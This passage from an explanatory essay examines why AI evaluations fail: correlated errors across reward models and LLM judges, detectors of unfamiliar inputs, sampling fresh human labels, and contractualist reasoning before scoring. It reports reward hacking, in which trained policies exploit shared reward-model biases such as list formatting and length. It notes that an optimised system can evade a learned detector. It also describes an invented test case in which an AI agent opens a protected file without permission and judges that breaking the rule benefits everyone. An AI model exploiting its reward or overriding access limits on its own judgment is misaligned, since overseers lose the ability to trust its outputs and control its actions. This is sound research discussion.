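| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

When the models share most of their errors, averaging helps least, but the models look most reliable because they agree. Adding more models can't bring the remaining error below ρσ².

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can find a shared error. Suppose three reward models all score answer A at 7 and answer B at 5. A may really be two points better, or it may be one point worse while all three models overrate it by three points because of its confident tone. The scores are identical in both cases, so developers need outside evidence of quality or a further assumption about the errors to tell the cases apart.

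The main experimental evidence comes from Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five pretraining runs (the initial training on general text). The largest models for judging summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Disagreement between models can therefore reveal differences that an accuracy test misses.

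Averaging also improved the summaries these models selected. Summaries chosen by a single model beat the base policy's in 85.3% of comparisons, compared with 87.3% when averaging five models from the same pretraining run and 90% when averaging five from different runs. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

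Shared errors became clear when Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against the averaged scores. A chatbot trained for helpfulness came to write about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of answers in the preference data were lists. Lists were about as common among preferred answers as among rejected ones, so the validity of list formatting was close to one half, and the one-cue formula would give it almost no weight. The preference for lists probably came from other features that accompany them, or from pretraining. Summaries roughly doubled in length when the reward model scored overall quality, but became shorter and contained fewer numbers when it scored factual accuracy. Policies trained against individual members of each ensemble changed in the same direction.

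Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models differ on close calls but can extrapolate in the same way far from the training data, which is where optimisation pushes the policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that combining reward models reduces reward hacking if each model is unbiased, but warns that models built from the same base may make the same mistakes.

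Language models used as judges can share many of their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine such models, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, or 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39). All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of the confusions on those items, the judges wrongly chose "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of all items.

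Afrin and Shihab tested five judges on 120 maths problems, with 32 answers to each from a small language model. Choosing answers by the average of the five scores gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. Using five judges together instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points and reduced how much the judges overstated the quality of the chosen answers. No more elaborate way of combining the scores was reliably better than the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the result may not carry over to stronger systems.

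### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares a new case with the training cases and flags it if it lies too far from them. The comparison usually relies on the network's internal representation, so the detector can miss changes in features that the representation leaves out.

The two-cue model illustrates this. Suppose detail and accuracy had a correlation of 0.8 in training, and a new answer is 1.5 standard deviations above average in detail and 1.5 below in accuracy. A detector that sees only detail finds nothing odd, since about 13% of training answers were at least as far from the average. One that sees both cues measures the distance as

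(x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²) = 22.5.

Only about one training answer in 77,000 was that unusual. The detector would catch cues that are no longer correlated, but only if it measures accuracy, which the evaluation leaves out.

The second network in Laidlaw's chi-squared method is a detector of this kind, because it is trained to distinguish the trained policy's cases from the base policy's. Such a detector is also a learned evaluation, so a system optimized to avoid its alarms may produce cases that the detector misses.

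An alarm also doesn't show whether the evaluation is wrong. Tetris programs evaluate unfamiliar positions well, while the delivery robot's evaluation of a depot is wrong even though the depot looks the same as before.

Amin and colleagues try to make old reward functions usable in unfamiliar situations. Their method, GIFT, uses a language model to infer a person's goal, such as packing art supplies, from demonstrations. When the robot encounters molding clay, the language model matches it to the paintbrush used in training because both serve the same purpose, and the old reward function scores the clay as if it were a paintbrush. GIFT treats irrelevant objects as distractors. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, GIFT ranked behaviour better than methods that matched objects by appearance or by similar names.

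GIFT can repair an evaluation that gives new objects arbitrary scores, but it relies on the language model to infer the right purpose. Treating two objects as equivalent also hides any difference between them that matters. If the clay is wet and would ruin a sketchbook in the same bag, the system can't detect the problem from a reward learned from dry paintbrushes.

### Fresh human labels

The most direct check is to ask people to compare the system's latest answers, then measure how often the evaluation agrees with their judgments. For a chatbot, these judgments are similar to the official flu figures, where last week's figure was a good forecast.

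Even a small sample can reveal a large, systematic error. Suppose a reward model was right in 90% of its original test pairs, and people now compare 100 random pairs of new answers. If the model gets 80 of these right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%, so its accuracy has probably fallen. The sample can also show which way the model errs. Suppose the longer answer is better in half of the pairs, but 16 of the 20 mistakes favour the longer answer. If mistakes were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

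A random sample can still miss rare errors. A fault that affects one pair in 100 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100 pairs. Further selection could make the fault common, so developers need to repeat the check as the policy changes.

In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tried to save effort by asking people only about answers on which the reward models disagreed. Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving found this no better than choosing answers at random. One possible explanation is that the models share errors, so the method uses labels where they differ and neglects cases where they agree and are wrong. Afrin and Shihab's own test of a similar method, with three training runs, was too imprecise to settle the question.

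A formal guarantee needs far more data than a warning does. Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on how much quality a system can lose by using a set of judges to select answers. They calculated it from 80 pairs of answers, using known solutions and a separate reward model as outside evidence. The allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical estimate of the error variance was 0.017, so the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

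Fresh labels can't expose a preference that annotators share with the model, such as a liking for flattery. Annotators may also miss a flaw in a long proof, and they can't judge advice whose consequences appear months later.

### Reasoning before scoring

Reward models that reason before they score can check calculations and also detect when a usual cue is misleading in a particular case. For example, an evaluator that considers the purpose of a condolence letter may identify that formal wording, which suits a contract, makes the letter cold. Reasoning is less useful if the evaluator lacks the relevant facts. Without information about the building work, it would still recommend the robot's old corridor.

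Always reasoning at length takes a lot of computation, so a system also needs to decide when to do it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make this choice when people's interests conflict. Contractualism holds that the right decision is one the affected people would agree to under fair conditions. Working out that agreement in full is often impractical, so Levine and colleagues suggest approximations ranging from fixed rules to simulated negotiations. They treat ordinary training on human preferences as one of the methods that need little computation, since it applies past judgments to similar new cases.

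The system should choose the method m that maximises

expected value of [product of everyone's gains − cost of using m].

Each person's gain is how much better off they are with an agreement than without one. Suppose the product of these gains is 6 when a quick rule fits the case and 0 when it doesn't, while a simulated negotiation always achieves 6. If we subtract 0.1 for using the rule and 1 for simulating the negotiation, the negotiation has the higher expected value when the chance that the rule doesn't fit exceeds 15%. The system has to estimate that chance to choose between them, so it still has to judge whether its quick rule fits.

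Levine and colleagues tested the idea by prompting four language models to use different methods on 240 invented cases. In one case, an AI agent had to decide whether to open a protected file without permission when its owner, a research collaborator, couldn't be reached. Following the usual rule gave the right answer in the 120 easy cases, while breaking it benefited everyone affected in the 120 hard ones.

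Models told to follow rules wrote little and did well on easy cases but poorly on hard ones. Those told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the most. Models told to choose a method based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake mostly used rules for easy cases and negotiation for hard ones. They were highly accurate while writing a moderate amount, and the smallest model seemed to benefit most from this approach. Models asked for a quick verdict with no guidance were also fairly accurate, though less so on hard cases.

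The test favours simulated negotiation, because Levine and colleagues wrote the cases and defined the right answer as the one such a negotiation would reach. The test also contained only two kinds of case, which were clearly different. Real changes may be harder to recognise, and a system that misclassifies an unusual case as ordinary will never start the slower evaluation. Levine and colleagues also didn't train a system against the slower evaluator, so the experiment doesn't show how reliable the evaluator would remain under selection.

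The proposal has another advantage if the system stores its reason for adopting a rule. A town may ban noise after 10 p.m. so that neighbours can sleep, but on New Year's Eve all the neighbours may agree to a late party. A system that has a record of the ban's purpose can allow the exception. A reward model that has learned only from past verdicts has no explicit record of their purpose, so it has less information to use when circumstances change.

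### Updating too much or too little

Once developers find an error, they still have to decide how much to update the evaluation. Byrnes worries that too much training teaches a planning agent to exploit its reward, which is a reason to stop early. But if they do, the agent's values will depend partly on accidents, such as the order in which it learned things.

Stopping the updates doesn't keep those values stable either, because the concepts behind them change as the agent learns. Suppose developers make "human flourishing" the agent's goal and then stop updating its values. New technology may later offer options that fit some parts of that concept and conflict with others. According to Byrnes, a person would think such an option over and consult their social instincts. An agent without similar instincts might form a preference almost at random, reject every option or become indifferent.

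One possible compromise is to update only when the feedback is trustworthy. Byrnes suggests that human compassion works partly like this: the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when people are present, but doesn't unlearn this when they are absent. An AI system might do the equivalent by learning only from outcomes that someone has checked. Byrnes does not present this as a solution, and he has since said that limiting updates is not the central reason people are kind.

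Today's language models are evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument, since they can reason in detail about moral situations unlike those in their training. Byrnes accepts that current models mostly do this well and attributes it to their imitation of human writing. He expects future systems to be influenced more by reinforcement learning and less by imitation.
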